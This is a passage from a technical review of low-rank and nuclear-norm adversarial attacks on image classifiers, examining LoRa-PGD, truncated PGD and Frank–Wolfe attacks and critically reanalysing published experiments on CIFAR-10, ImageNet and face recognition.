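Even the first ℓ∞ step can leave the span, because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. If the gradient at two pixels is (3, 1), the sign step is (1, 1), which is not a multiple of the gradient. The random starting point that many PGD attacks use adds another component outside the span.

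There is still good evidence that a few directions dominate. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) found that perturbations align with the dominant singular vectors of the Jacobian, so attacks favour some of the C available directions over others. It also found that robust models are much closer to linear around the data than standard models, so the one-image bound should describe attacks on robust models better. However, each of these singular vectors is an image-sized pattern of pixels, which can have any matrix rank.

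It is less clear whether different images share these directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that singular values measured across images fall quickly, which suggests that they do. But when Liu and colleagues restricted a black-box attack to the leading principal components of gradients from 9,000 images, it did only about as well as the unrestricted attack, while an attack using a nonlinear autoencoder did much better. This is a weak test of a shared linear subspace because they kept 9,024 components. If each image supplied one gradient, that many components could span all the gradients, so the restriction may have removed very little.

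### What the singular-value histograms measure

The empirical argument relies mainly on histograms. Savostianova and colleagues attacked 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with PGD and plotted the relative change in the images' singular values. They observed that PGD mostly affects the lower part of an image's singular value spectrum, and inferred that the perturbations are approximately low-rank.

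Liu and colleagues made similar histograms for PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, using 1,000 images in each setting. They tested three standard architectures on ImageNet, a robust ImageNet model, and a model for CUB-200, a photo dataset of 200 bird species. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200. They concluded that perturbations largely occupy a few dominant directions.

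These histograms compare the singular values of the clean and attacked images, not those of the perturbation. For example, suppose the image is a matrix with rows (8, 0) and (0, 2), whose singular values are 8 and 2. Adding 0.1 to every entry is a rank-one change, yet it raises both singular values by about 0.1. Adding a matrix with rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0) is a rank-two change with two equal singular values, which is as far from low-rank as a two-by-two matrix can be, yet it raises the image's singular values by only 0.001 each. The rank-two change would therefore look more concentrated in a histogram than the rank-one change.

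*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) gives a formula for how a small perturbation δ changes an image's singular values. The i-th singular value changes by about uᵢᵀδvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the image's i-th singular vectors. The values uᵢᵀδvᵢ are the diagonal entries of δ written in the basis of those vectors, and in a 224×224 channel they make up only 224 of the 50,176 entries. To first order, the other entries rotate the singular vectors without changing the singular values.

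The formula also accounts for the changes in the lower part of the spectrum. No singular value of the image can change by more than the largest singular value of the perturbation, but a change of a given size is proportionally greater for a small singular value than for a large one. When Kumar attacked a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit, the first few singular values, which were much larger than the rest, barely changed in relative terms, while those from about the fifth onward changed a lot. The lower part of the spectrum contains most of the singular values in such an image, so large relative changes there are little evidence of low rank.

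White noise would also leave many of the relative changes near zero. If δ is white noise, the typical first-order change in a singular value equals the typical change in a pixel. With a budget of 8/255, this change is at most about 0.03, whereas a uniform mid-grey 224×224 channel has a singular value of 112. Neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a histogram for random noise of the same size, so it is hard to say whether 70% or 80% is unusual.

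Kumar used the same pattern to build a detector, and its success is some evidence against low rank. The detector sums the squares of an image's small singular values and flags the image if the total is unusually low or high compared with clean training images. With a false-positive rate of about 10%, it caught every attacked image of handwritten digits and about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. A rank-three perturbation can add at most three non-zero singular values to an image, so its ability to raise a long tail of small singular values is limited. But all the attacks in this test capped the change to each pixel, and taking signs often raises the rank. The detector can also work when only a small share of the perturbation's energy reaches the tail, so its success does not show how large that share is.

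### Swapping singular values between clean and attacked images

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether attacks fool the model by changing an image's singular values. They replaced the singular values of each attacked CIFAR-10 image with those of the clean image and kept the attacked image's singular vectors. They then measured accuracy on ResNet-18 models from four adversarial training methods.

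For PGD, restoring the clean singular values raised accuracy only slightly, so most of the attack's effect remained in the singular vectors, which the histograms don't show. An attack can even work through the singular vectors alone. Multiplying a channel by an orthogonal matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, as Li and colleagues prove, but the difference between the new and original channels can have full rank.

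For the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, the swap raised accuracy significantly, and Li and colleagues conclude that these attacks act mainly through singular values.

 

Another possible explanation is that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation, so its adversarial images lie just past the decision boundary, where almost any further edit could undo the attack. One of AutoAttack's component attacks also minimises the perturbation. Comparing the swap with a random edit of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

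### Direct measurements of perturbations

Savostianova and colleagues also computed the nuclear norms of ten-step PGD perturbations for 5,000 images per dataset, and found smaller values for robust models than for standard ones. They describe the attacks on standard models as stronger in this sense. But in their main comparisons, every PGD perturbation had the same ℓ2 norm, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. If the perturbations measured here did too, a smaller nuclear norm means that the energy is less evenly spread over singular values or colour channels, so perturbations against robust models are probably closer to low-rank than those against standard models.

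An experiment on images supports the same conclusion. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) reconstructed 1,000 ImageNet images at every possible rank and tested standard and robust ResNet-50 models on them. The standard model's accuracy rose sharply between ranks 50 and 100, although a person would notice almost no difference from the added rank-one components. The robust model depended much less on those components, and at low ranks its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than the standard model's. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on images without their three leading components still reached 28% accuracy on normal images, compared with 10% for guessing.

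Standard models are thus sensitive to an image's weaker layers, which an attacker can exploit. This might also explain why Liu and colleagues found relative changes more tightly clustered around zero for their robust model, since a perturbation that acts on an image's leading layers changes singular values that are already large, and the relative change is therefore small. The link to rank is indirect, though, because a pattern can be weak in the image but dominant in the perturbation. At least one defence deletes random pixels and fills them in by matrix completion. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) point out in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* that it relies on perturbations lacking the low-rank structure of natural images.

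Cho and colleagues report singular value spectra for PGD perturbations of 500 face portraits at 256×256 pixels. They counted the singular values above Gavish and Donoho's threshold, which is 2.858 times the median singular value. The median count was 11 out of 256, and the middle half of the counts lay between 9 and 13. White noise would give a count of about zero, so the perturbations clearly have some low-rank structure.

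Yet the layers above the threshold held only 27.5% of the energy on average. By the quarter-circle law, the top 11 layers of a 256×256 white-noise matrix would hold about 15%. The perturbations are more concentrated than noise, but nearly three-quarters of their energy is in the layers below the threshold.

Some of the tail may be left over from the start of the attack. Cho and colleagues start their own method from uniform noise that fills the budget of 16/255, which has a root-mean-square pixel change of about 9.2/255. The image quality that they report for plain PGD implies about 10.4/255 for the finished perturbation. If plain PGD had the same kind of start, leftover noise could be a large part of the total. But the tail is not just harmless noise, because removing it weakened the attack considerably:

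| Perturbation | Attack success rate | Root-mean-square pixel change, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.10% | 10.4 |
| PGD, cut to rank 11 once at the end | 46.80% | 5.3 |
| PGD, cut to rank 11 after every step | 85.50% | 6.8 |

An attack succeeds here if a face recogniser that the attacker did not use fails to match the portrait with another photograph of the same person. The recogniser also fails on 9% of unperturbed portraits. The pixel changes are estimates based on the reported image quality.

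Cutting the finished perturbation to rank 11 roughly halved its size, and Cho and colleagues did not scale it back up, so part of the lost success is due to size alone. Cutting after every step preserved almost all of the success with a perturbation about a third smaller than plain PGD's. The later steps could adapt to the limit, and the leading layers changed a great deal as they did. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces and about 0.04 is the average for random ones, the overlap between steps 10 and 100 was 0.30 for the column patterns and 0.38 for the row patterns. By step 70, both overlaps with the final patterns were about 0.95. Effective low-rank perturbations existed for these models, but the leading layers of an ordinary perturbation were a poor substitute.

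Savostianova and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for truncating the perturbation at the end, which gave essentially the same robust accuracy in their tests as searching for a low-rank perturbation from the start. Their lowest limit was 10% of full rank, compared with about 4% for the face portraits, and they tested each perturbation on the model they had used to compute it.

The median ℓ2 norm of Liu and colleagues' truncated Carlini–Wagner perturbations was 7% above the original. This result is harder to interpret because the paper does not explain how the norm grew or report how many rebuilt perturbations still fooled the model. The earlier estimate that the top 20% of layers held about 87% of the energy assumes that the researchers scaled up each truncated perturbation until it fooled the model. If they instead optimised again under the rank limit, the result shows only that low-rank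 perturbations of nearly the same size exist.

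## Factorised gradient attacks and their measured strength at each rank

An attacker can get a low-rank perturbation from PGD by truncating the finished perturbation to the chosen rank, by truncating after every step, or by searching directly over two thin matrices whose product has at most that rank. Savostianova and colleagues used the third method and named their attack LoRa-PGD, after LoRA, which fine-tunes language models by learning each change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin ones. On robust models, LoRa-PGD was slightly weaker than PGD at equal ℓ2 norm and much stronger at equal nuclear norm. A larger ℓ2 norm probably explains most or all of its advantage at equal nuclear norm.

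### How LoRa-PGD works

For each colour channel of N×M pixels, the attack keeps a matrix U with r columns and a matrix V with r rows. It scales both to length one at the start and then repeats three operations:

1. Multiply U by V in every channel, scale the result to ℓ2 norm τ, add it to the image, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to U and with respect to V.
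3. Scale each gradient to length one and add it to its factor.

After the last step, the attack multiplies, scales and clips once more.

The gradients follow from the chain rule. Let G be the gradient with respect to the perturbed pixels, with zeros where clipping is active. Let P = UV, and let D be P scaled to length one. Lengthening P has no effect, because the attack rescales it anyway, so only the part of G perpendicular to D matters:

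H = G − ⟨G, D⟩D

The gradient for U is then proportional to HVᵀ and the gradient for V to UᵀH. Each requires one matrix multiplication beyond the gradient that PGD needs, so a step takes little more computation than a PGD step.

The attack has no step size to tune, but each step turns a factor by a smaller angle than the step before. Rescaling a factor doesn't change the perturbation, so each factor's gradient is perpendicular to the factor. Every unit step therefore adds one to the factor's squared length. A factor that starts at length one turns by 45 degrees on the first step and by about 18 degrees on the tenth.

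Suppose a linear loss has the earlier two-by-two gradient matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and that r = 1 and τ = 1. The best rank-one perturbation raises the loss by σ1 ≈ 6.71. U starts as the column (1, 0) and V as zero. U doesn't change on the first step, because its gradient is multiplied by V, which is zero. V becomes (1, 0), so the perturbation changes only the top left pixel and raises the loss by 3, or 45% of the optimum. On the second step U becomes (1, 1), the perturbation covers the left column, and the increase in loss grows to 4.95, or 74% of the optimum. On the third step both factors change and the increase reaches 6.63, or 99%.

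Progress can be much slower. If the factors contain exactly the second singular layer of this gradient, both their gradients are zero, even though the first layer would be three times as strong. The factors' updates depend only on the parts of the gradient that share a row or column pattern with the current perturbation. A slight tilt toward the stronger layer would grow with each step, but a ten-step attack may end before it grows enough. PGD doesn't have this problem because it adds the whole gradient.

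Clipping pixel values to the valid range can raise a perturbation's rank above the limit. A perturbation that brightens every pixel equally has rank one, but if a 32×32 channel has a white line along its diagonal, clipping removes the change there and leaves a matrix of rank 32. An attacker who stores U and V can reproduce the clipped perturbation by multiplying them and clipping again.

Savostianova and colleagues formulate the attack for any norm but test only ℓ2 and nuclear-norm budgets. Under an ℓ∞ budget, scaling UV would have to stop when one pixel reached the cap, which would leave most others well below it.

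### Where the search starts

As in LoRA, the random start draws one factor from a Gaussian distribution and sets the other to zero. Liu and colleagues explain that the zero factor makes LoRA training begin from the original weights. In the attack, it makes the search begin from the clean image. As written, the algorithm would then divide zero by zero, so the code presumably adds a small constant to the denominator. The first step fits V to the gradient while U is still random. For rank three and 32 rows, U's random columns capture about 3/32 of the gradient's energy, which gives about 31% of the full-rank strength under a linear loss.

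The other two starts use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-budget sign step. The "transfer" start computes the FGSM perturbation on the standard model and reuses it against the others. The "warm-up" start computes it on the model under attack. In both cases, LoRa-PGD keeps the leading r singular layers of the perturbation and continues the attack from them.

The choice of starting point did not affect robust accuracy under PGD, but it did under LoRa-PGD, where the warm-up start was usually the best on robust models. Against the Wong 2020 model on ImageNet at 50% relative rank, LoRa-PGD left 34.2% of predictions unchanged with the random start and 32.6% with the warm-up start, compared with 30.4% for PGD. A sizeable part of the apparent weakness of low-rank attacks in the random-start results therefore comes from the search missing stronger low-rank perturbations.

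### Truncation as an alternative

Savostianova and colleagues leave truncated PGD out of their accuracy tables because truncating a finished PGD perturbation gave essentially the same robust accuracy as LoRa-PGD. They don't state whether they scaled the truncated perturbation back up to τ. If the accuracies did match, factorising saves time but doesn't find better perturbations.

The timings below are in milliseconds per batch of 100 images on an NVIDIA A100 processor, with both low-rank attacks at 10% relative rank.

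| Model | PGD | LoRa-PGD | Truncated PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 275 | 287 | 378 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang 2023 | 326 | 335 | 438 |
| ImageNet, standard | 717 | 728 | 3,167 |
| ImageNet, Liu 2023 | 9,941 | 9,964 | 12,247 |

The singular value decomposition adds about 1 ms per CIFAR-10 image and 23 to 25 ms per ImageNet image, whatever the model. It more than quadruples the time on the standard ImageNet model but adds only 23% on the much slower Liu 2023 model. Truncation to 50% took almost exactly as long as truncation to 10%, which suggests that the code computed every singular component before truncating. Computing only the leading components would probably reduce the added time.

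Truncating after every step, as Cho and colleagues do for face portraits, costs more still but lets the later steps adapt. After each gradient step they clip the perturbation to ±16/255, cut each channel to rank r, and clip again, which may raise the rank slightly. They tested several rank limits on 500 pairs of portraits, without the method's other components:

| Rank limit, out of 256 | Attack success rate |
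|---|---|
| none | 86.10% |
| 45 | 87.90% |
| 30 | 87.75% |
| 20 | 88.25% |
| 11 | 85.50% |

Three of the rank-limited attacks did slightly better than the unlimited one. This could happen even with a perfect search, because Cho and colleagues computed each perturbation on three face recognisers and scored it on a fourth. A rank limit may remove parts of the perturbation that work only on the first three. The differences are about two percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that limits down to about 4% of full rank barely weaken this attack.

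The attack did need to keep changing its patterns. In another test, Cho and colleagues fixed the 11 row and 11 column patterns partway through a 100-step run, so later steps could adjust only 121 numbers per channel. The success rate fell to 33.20% when the patterns were fixed after step 10, to 77.45% after step 30, and to 84.70% after step 70. Part of the drop at step 10 occurred because the perturbation was smaller, by about a quarter judging from the reported image quality. Even so, patterns from early in a run seem to be poor ones to fix. LoRa-PGD can change its starting patterns, but it had only ten steps to do so in the LoRa-PGD experiments. Cho and colleagues cite LoRa-PGD but don't test it, so there is no direct comparison between factorising and truncating at every step.

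### Strength at equal ℓ2 norm

The main experiments used 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On each dataset, Savostianova and colleagues attacked one standard model and four robust models from RobustBench, labelled by first author and year. Each attack ran once, for ten steps. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. Relative ranks ranged from 10% to 50%. For CIFAR-10, the reported storage sizes imply ranks of 3, 6, 10, 13 and 16.

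The table gives the share of predictions that each attack left unchanged, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The attacks in the equal-ℓ2 columns use the warm-up start.

| Model | 10% rank, equal ℓ2 | 50% rank, equal ℓ2 | PGD | 50% rank, equal nuclear | 10% rank, equal nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Wang 2023 | 88.3% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 82.2% | 71.8% |
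| Rebuffi 2021 | 83.3% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 77.9% | 67.9% |
| Augustin 2020 | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 67.5% |
| Rice 2020 | 74.7% | 71.1% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wong 2020 | 34.7% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 20.8% | 14.6% |
| Liu 2023 | 69.2% | 68.6% | 67.5% | 62.4% | 56.8% |
| Engstrom 2019 | 46.0% | 44.6% | 42.5% | 32.2% | 26.5% |
| Salman 2020 | 44.0% | 42.6% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 23.7% |

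At equal ℓ2 norm, PGD was stronger than LoRa-PGD in all 120 comparisons, which covered eight robust models at every rank and from every start. The gaps were often small. Against Wang 2023, LoRa-PGD left between 85.7% and 88.7% of predictions unchanged, depending on the rank and the start, compared with 85.0% for PGD. Against Wong 2020, LoRa-PGD left 32.6% to 35.6% unchanged, compared with 30.4% for PGD.

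On the standard CIFAR-10 model, LoRa-PGD beat PGD in 7 of 15 settings, leaving as few as 0.9% of predictions unchanged. PGD could also have produced any of the low-rank perturbations, so it must have missed stronger perturbations on some images. PGD's step size may be the reason. In the formula that Savostianova and colleagues give for PGD, every step is as long as the whole budget, which makes the search coarse, whereas LoRa-PGD's steps become finer. The experiments relied on an existing attack library, so they may have used a different step size.

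These results allow a rough version of the test suggested by the linear model. If the gradient were white noise, an attack restricted to 10% relative rank would keep about 56% of its strength. On the robust CIFAR-10 models, LoRa-PGD at that rank changed 78% to 84% as many predictions as PGD did. If the number of changed predictions is roughly proportional to an attack's strength, these models' gradients have clearly more energy in their leading layers than noise has. On ImageNet the figures are 93% to 95%, but proportionality is less likely to hold there because PGD often changed more than half of all predictions.

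At 50% relative rank, LoRa-PGD changed 95% to 98% as many predictions as PGD. Noise limited to that rank would keep about 95% of its strength, so this result is not evidence of any special structure. It also may not measure the effect of rank. With the random start, raising the relative rank from 30% to 50% against Wong 2020 lowered the share of unchanged predictions only from 34.4% to 34.2%, well above PGD's 30.4%. This plateau suggests that the search over factors was limiting the attack. Running LoRa-PGD at full rank would separate the effect of the search from that of rank, but Savostianova and colleagues stopped at 50%.

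The absolute percentages are harder to interpret. The formula for robust accuracy counts all unchanged predictions, including wrong ones, but the results look more like ordinary accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the largest Wang 2023 model at 95.54% on clean images and 84.97% under AutoAttack with the same ℓ2 budget. Raising the loss on an image that the model already misclassifies usually leaves the wrong label in place, so the formula should have given about 89% under PGD, not 85.0%. Either the code computed ordinary accuracy or the experiment used a less robust version of the model. If it was ordinary accuracy on the largest model, the 10% attack caused about 69% as many new errors as PGD rather than 78%, but this is still above the noise baseline.

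The ImageNet results also fit poorly with the stated budget. An ℓ2 norm of 0.25, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each pixel value by about 0.16/255. RobustBench's example for ImageNet allows changes of 4/255, about 24 times as much. The Wong 2020 result implies that the smaller perturbation changed 70% of a robust model's predictions. That would be surprising, so the effective budget may have been larger than 0.25. If the same discrepancy applied to both attacks, their ranking would still hold.

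Another weakness is that Savostianova and colleagues didn't compare LoRa-PGD with AutoAttack. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 images, a robust model had 58% accuracy under a simple PGD attack and 52% under two of AutoAttack's components. That six-point difference is larger than any gap between LoRa-PGD and PGD on the robust models. Comparison with a stronger unrestricted attack could therefore make the rank limit appear to reduce attack strength more. This may matter less for Wang 2023, where PGD's result is already close to the published AutoAttack figure.

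Savostianova and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024, and it does not seem to have been revised or independently replicated since. Savostianova (2025) presents the attack again in a doctoral thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning*, and concludes that training against it can make models more robust.

### Strength at equal nuclear norm

For the second comparison, Savostianova and colleagues ran PGD with its usual ℓ2 budget, measured the nuclear norm of the resulting perturbation, and scaled LoRa-PGD's perturbation to the same nuclear norm. LoRa-PGD beat PGD on all ten models at every rank. On the robust models, the lowest rank always did best. Against the Wang 2023 model, PGD left 85.0% of predictions unchanged, while LoRa-PGD at 10% relative rank left 71.8% unchanged.

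Matching the nuclear norms gives LoRa-PGD a larger ℓ2 norm than PGD. If the PGD perturbation has 32 equal singular values in each channel and the LoRa-PGD perturbation has three, the LoRa-PGD perturbation's ℓ2 norm is √(32/3) ≈ 3.3 times as large. Its ℓ2 budget would then be about 1.6 instead of 0.5.

Real perturbations don't have perfectly flat spectra. If the PGD perturbation has the singular values of white noise and the low-rank one has the leading singular values of such noise, the quarter-circle law gives a ratio of about 2.8. The table below shows both estimates at each rank, next to the results for Wang 2023. The last column is the number of predictions changed at equal nuclear norm divided by the number changed at equal ℓ2 norm with the warm-up start.

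| Relative rank | Rank | ℓ2 norm ÷ PGD's, flat spectra | ℓ2 norm ÷ PGD's, noise spectra | Unchanged, equal ℓ2 | Unchanged, equal nuclear | Ratio of changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 88.3% | 71.8% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 86.7% | 77.6% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 86.2% | 80.8% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 13 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 85.8% | 81.6% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 85.7% | 82.2% | 1.2 |

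The number of changed predictions rises by about as much as the estimated ℓ2 norm, or slightly less. If the percentages are really ordinary accuracies of the largest Wang 2023 model, the last column would run from about 3.3 down to 1.4, close to the estimates for flat spectra. Either way, the larger ℓ2 norm is enough to explain the advantage, including its growth at low rank. The match is approximate because Savostianova and colleagues don't report the ℓ2 norms of these perturbations, and the number of changed predictions may not grow in proportion to the norm.

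A better control would be full-rank PGD at the larger ℓ2 norm. PGD was stronger on every robust model when both attacks had the same ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, where that norm was 0.5, PGD would probably still be stronger if both attacks had a norm of 1.6.

Matching nuclear norms could still make sense if the nuclear norm indicated how visible a perturbation is. Savostianova and colleagues compared example images from CIFAR-10 and judged all the attacks similarly imperceptible at every rank, including those with matched nuclear norms. They didn't test this with other viewers or a perceptual measure. Their judgement needs better support because an ℓ2 norm of 1.6 corresponds to a typical change of about 7.5/255 per pixel value, compared with 2.3/255 for a norm of 0.5.

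PGD was also a weak baseline under this budget, because it searched for the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 norm and ignored the nuclear norm. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation of a given nuclear norm has rank one. A fair comparison would use an unrestricted attack that optimises under the nuclear-norm limit itself. Kazemi and colleagues point out that PGD would then need a full singular value decomposition at every step, and they use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which avoids this.

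## Attacks limited by the nuclear norm

An attacker can limit the nuclear norm of a perturbation instead of fixing its rank, and let the optimisation determine the rank. Kazemi and colleagues developed this approach in their 2020 preprint and expanded the experiments in a journal version. They allow every perturbation with a nuclear norm of at most ρ, a set called a nuclear-norm ball. Combettes and Pokutta (2021) explain in *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* that, for a single channel, this ball is the smallest convex set containing all rank-one matrices of ℓ2 norm ρ. Because the ball is convex, any average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, which is not true under a rank limit.

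A nuclear-norm ball of radius ρ allows high-rank perturbations, but it limits their ℓ2 norm more tightly when their singular values are spread evenly. In a 32×32 channel, a perturbation with 32 equal singular values can have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.18ρ, compared with ρ for a rank-one perturbation.

### The Frank–Wolfe attack

The attack starts from the clean image and repeats three operations in each colour channel:

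1. Compute the gradient G of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Find the point S of the ball that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. This is the rank-one optimum ρu1v1ᵀ, where u1 and v1 are the top singular vectors of G.
3. Move part of the way there: δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γS, with γ between 0 and 1.

The new δ is a weighted average of two points in the ball, so it stays in the ball and needs no projection. Kazemi and colleagues set γ to ⟨G, S − δ⟩/(L‖S − δ‖²), capped at 1, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes.

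Each step adds at most one to the rank of each channel, so stopping after three steps keeps the rank at three or less. Suppose ρ = 1 and the first step goes all the way to a rank-one matrix. If the next S has rows and columns perpendicular to those of the first matrix, and γ is 0.25, the singular values become 0.75 and 0.25. The nuclear norm stays at 1, but the ℓ2 norm falls from 1 to 0.79.

The experiments used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and up to 100 on ImageNet, which allows ranks of up to 20 out of 32 and 100 out of 224. But the perturbations stayed close to rank one, judging from their norms. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, successful perturbations at radius 1 had an average nuclear norm of 1.01 and an average ℓ2 norm of 1.64. A nuclear norm summed over channels could not be smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so the radius must apply to each channel separately or to an average. If each of three channels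 has a nuclear norm of 1, the ℓ2 norm can reach √3 ≈ 1.73, but only if every channel has rank one. For the ℓ2 norm to be 1.64, the leading rank-one layers of the three channels must together hold at least about 88% of the energy.

Kazemi and colleagues clip pixel values only after the last step, and clipping can push a perturbation out of the nuclear norm ball. For example, if a perturbation brightens every pixel of a 32×32 channel by one unit and clipping removes the brightening along the diagonal, the nuclear norm rises from 32 to 62. This probably explains why perturbations of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, had an average nuclear norm of 1.26 when the ball's radius was 1.

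### Why one singular pair is enough

PGD on the same ball would need a projection after every step. The projection subtracts the same amount from every singular value and replaces negative results with zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining values add up to ρ. For singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 and ρ = 4, it subtracts 1 and leaves 3 and 1. The attacker doesn't know in advance how many singular values will stay above zero, so the usual method computes the full singular value decomposition.

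For an n×m channel, the time a full decomposition takes grows as nm times the smaller of n and m. A Frank–Wolfe step needs only the top pair of singular vectors, which the Lanczos algorithm finds by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. Each multiplication takes about nm operations. Combettes and Pokutta timed both computations on random matrices and found that the advantage of computing only the top pair grew with matrix size. Projecting at every step would make PGD roughly 35 times slower on the standard ImageNet model used by Savostianova and colleagues, judging by their timings.

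In the preprint, Kazemi and colleagues also ran PGD on the nuclear-norm ball. At radius 3, it left a robust CIFAR-10 model with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% for Frank–Wolfe. Both methods searched the same set, so PGD must have stopped far short of the best perturbation, perhaps because its steps were too small. The gap between them does not measure the strength of nuclear-norm perturbations in general.

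A similar gap appears under an ℓ1 budget, where each Frank–Wolfe step moves toward a change in a single pixel value. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, ran ten steps on a standard CIFAR-10 model with 94.4% clean accuracy. Frank–Wolfe reduced accuracy to 92.1%, and PGD only to 94.2%. PGD changed almost every value in each image, while Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 on average because many steps returned to the same pixel.

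Frank–Wolfe isn't always the best search method. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, looked for a single perturbation that would hide objects from a detector in every frame of a clip. On footage of a street crossing, they tested three attacks with similar average nuclear norms, between 36 and 39. The detector drew 82% as many boxes as on clean video under a Frank–Wolfe attack, 48% under LoRa-PGD at 10% relative rank, and 19% under their own method, which penalises the nuclear norm instead of capping it. However, Frank–Wolfe ran for only 30 steps, while the other two ran for 100.

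### Confining the change to parts of the image

A group-nuclear norm is the sum of the perturbation's nuclear norms over separate regions of the image. The limit applies to this sum, so a Frank–Wolfe step adds a rank-one change only in the region with the largest expected gain. After a few steps, most regions may still be unchanged.

The best region is the one whose gradient has the largest top singular value. Kazemi and colleagues' formula instead selects the region with the largest sum of singular values, which can be a worse choice. If one region's gradient has singular values 3 and 3 and another's has 4 and 1, the formula selects the first, which gains 3ρ, although the second would gain 4ρ. The preprint's appendix gives the correct dual norm for the group version, so the formula may be a mistake that isn't in the code.

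A weighted version multiplies each region's nuclear norm by a weight w, which limits changes there to ρ/w. Kazemi and colleagues give low weights to regions with high pixel variance, because people notice changes less in busy areas.

On the same robust CIFAR-10 model, the plain attack at radius 1 changed almost all 1,024 pixels and left accuracy at 32.6%. The group attack needed radius 3 to reach a similar accuracy, 34.6%, but changed only 225 pixels on average. Its ℓ2 norm was higher, at 2.02 compared with 1.64. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, note that such attacks are hard to optimise because the problem is non-convex and involves the norms of many pixel groups. They propose a two-phase algorithm and report a 50.9% gain in group-wise sparsity on CIFAR-10.

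### Strength on CIFAR-10

Kazemi and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The models had clean accuracy of 81–87%, which PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced to 50–53%. A Frank–Wolfe attack limited by the nuclear norm reduced it to 41–44% at radius 1 and to about 3% at radius 3. According to the preprint, the perturbations' average ℓ2 norms were about 1.3 to 1.4 at radius 1 and 3.0 to 3.4 at radius 3, compared with 1.7 for PGD. At radius 1, the nuclear-norm attack therefore lowered accuracy more than PGD with a smaller ℓ2 norm, but its stronger result at radius 3 came from perturbations about twice as large as PGD's.

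That still doesn't make Frank–Wolfe an efficient attack in ℓ2 terms, because PGD was run under an ℓ∞ limit, which these models had been trained to resist, and was not designed to keep the ℓ2 norm low. An attack designed for ℓ2 did better than either. In a later test on one of the three models, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of only 1.0 reduced accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 38.0% for Frank–Wolfe at radius 1.

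The most informative comparison uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 that was trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations and has 90% clean accuracy. The norms are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy | ℓ2 norm | Nuclear norm | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, nuclear radius 1 | 32.6% | 1.64 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 65.7% | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
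| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 33.7% | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.12 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 24.2% | 1.68 | 4.10 | 0.03 |

The nuclear attack is far stronger than AutoAttack when their perturbations have equal nuclear norm, but weaker than even the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack when the ℓ2 norms are nearly equal. To match the damage AutoAttack does with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, the nuclear attack needs a 64% larger ℓ2 norm but only half the nuclear norm.

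In the linear model, this means a nearly rank-one attack keeps about 61% of full strength at equal ℓ2 norm. A rank-one attack on a white-noise gradient of this size would keep about 35%, so the model's gradients seem to have low-rank structure. If anything, 61% is an underestimate, because AutoAttack also searches more thoroughly.

These figures also directly measure ordinary perturbations on an object classifier. If the nuclear norms are averages over channels, AutoAttack's perturbations at ℓ2 1.0 have a nuclear norm at least 3.6 times their ℓ2 norm in a typical channel. This ratio is 1 for rank one and about 4.8 for white noise, so the perturbations are more concentrated than noise but far from rank one. The ratio cannot exceed the square root of the rank, so the typical rank must be at least 13.

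Kazemi and colleagues also tested the matrix-completion defence, but low-rank perturbations had no clear advantage against it. On three CIFAR-10 models with this defence, PGD reduced accuracy to 5–13%, while Frank–Wolfe reduced it to 30–48% at radius 1 and 4–18% at radius 3.

### The ImageNet result

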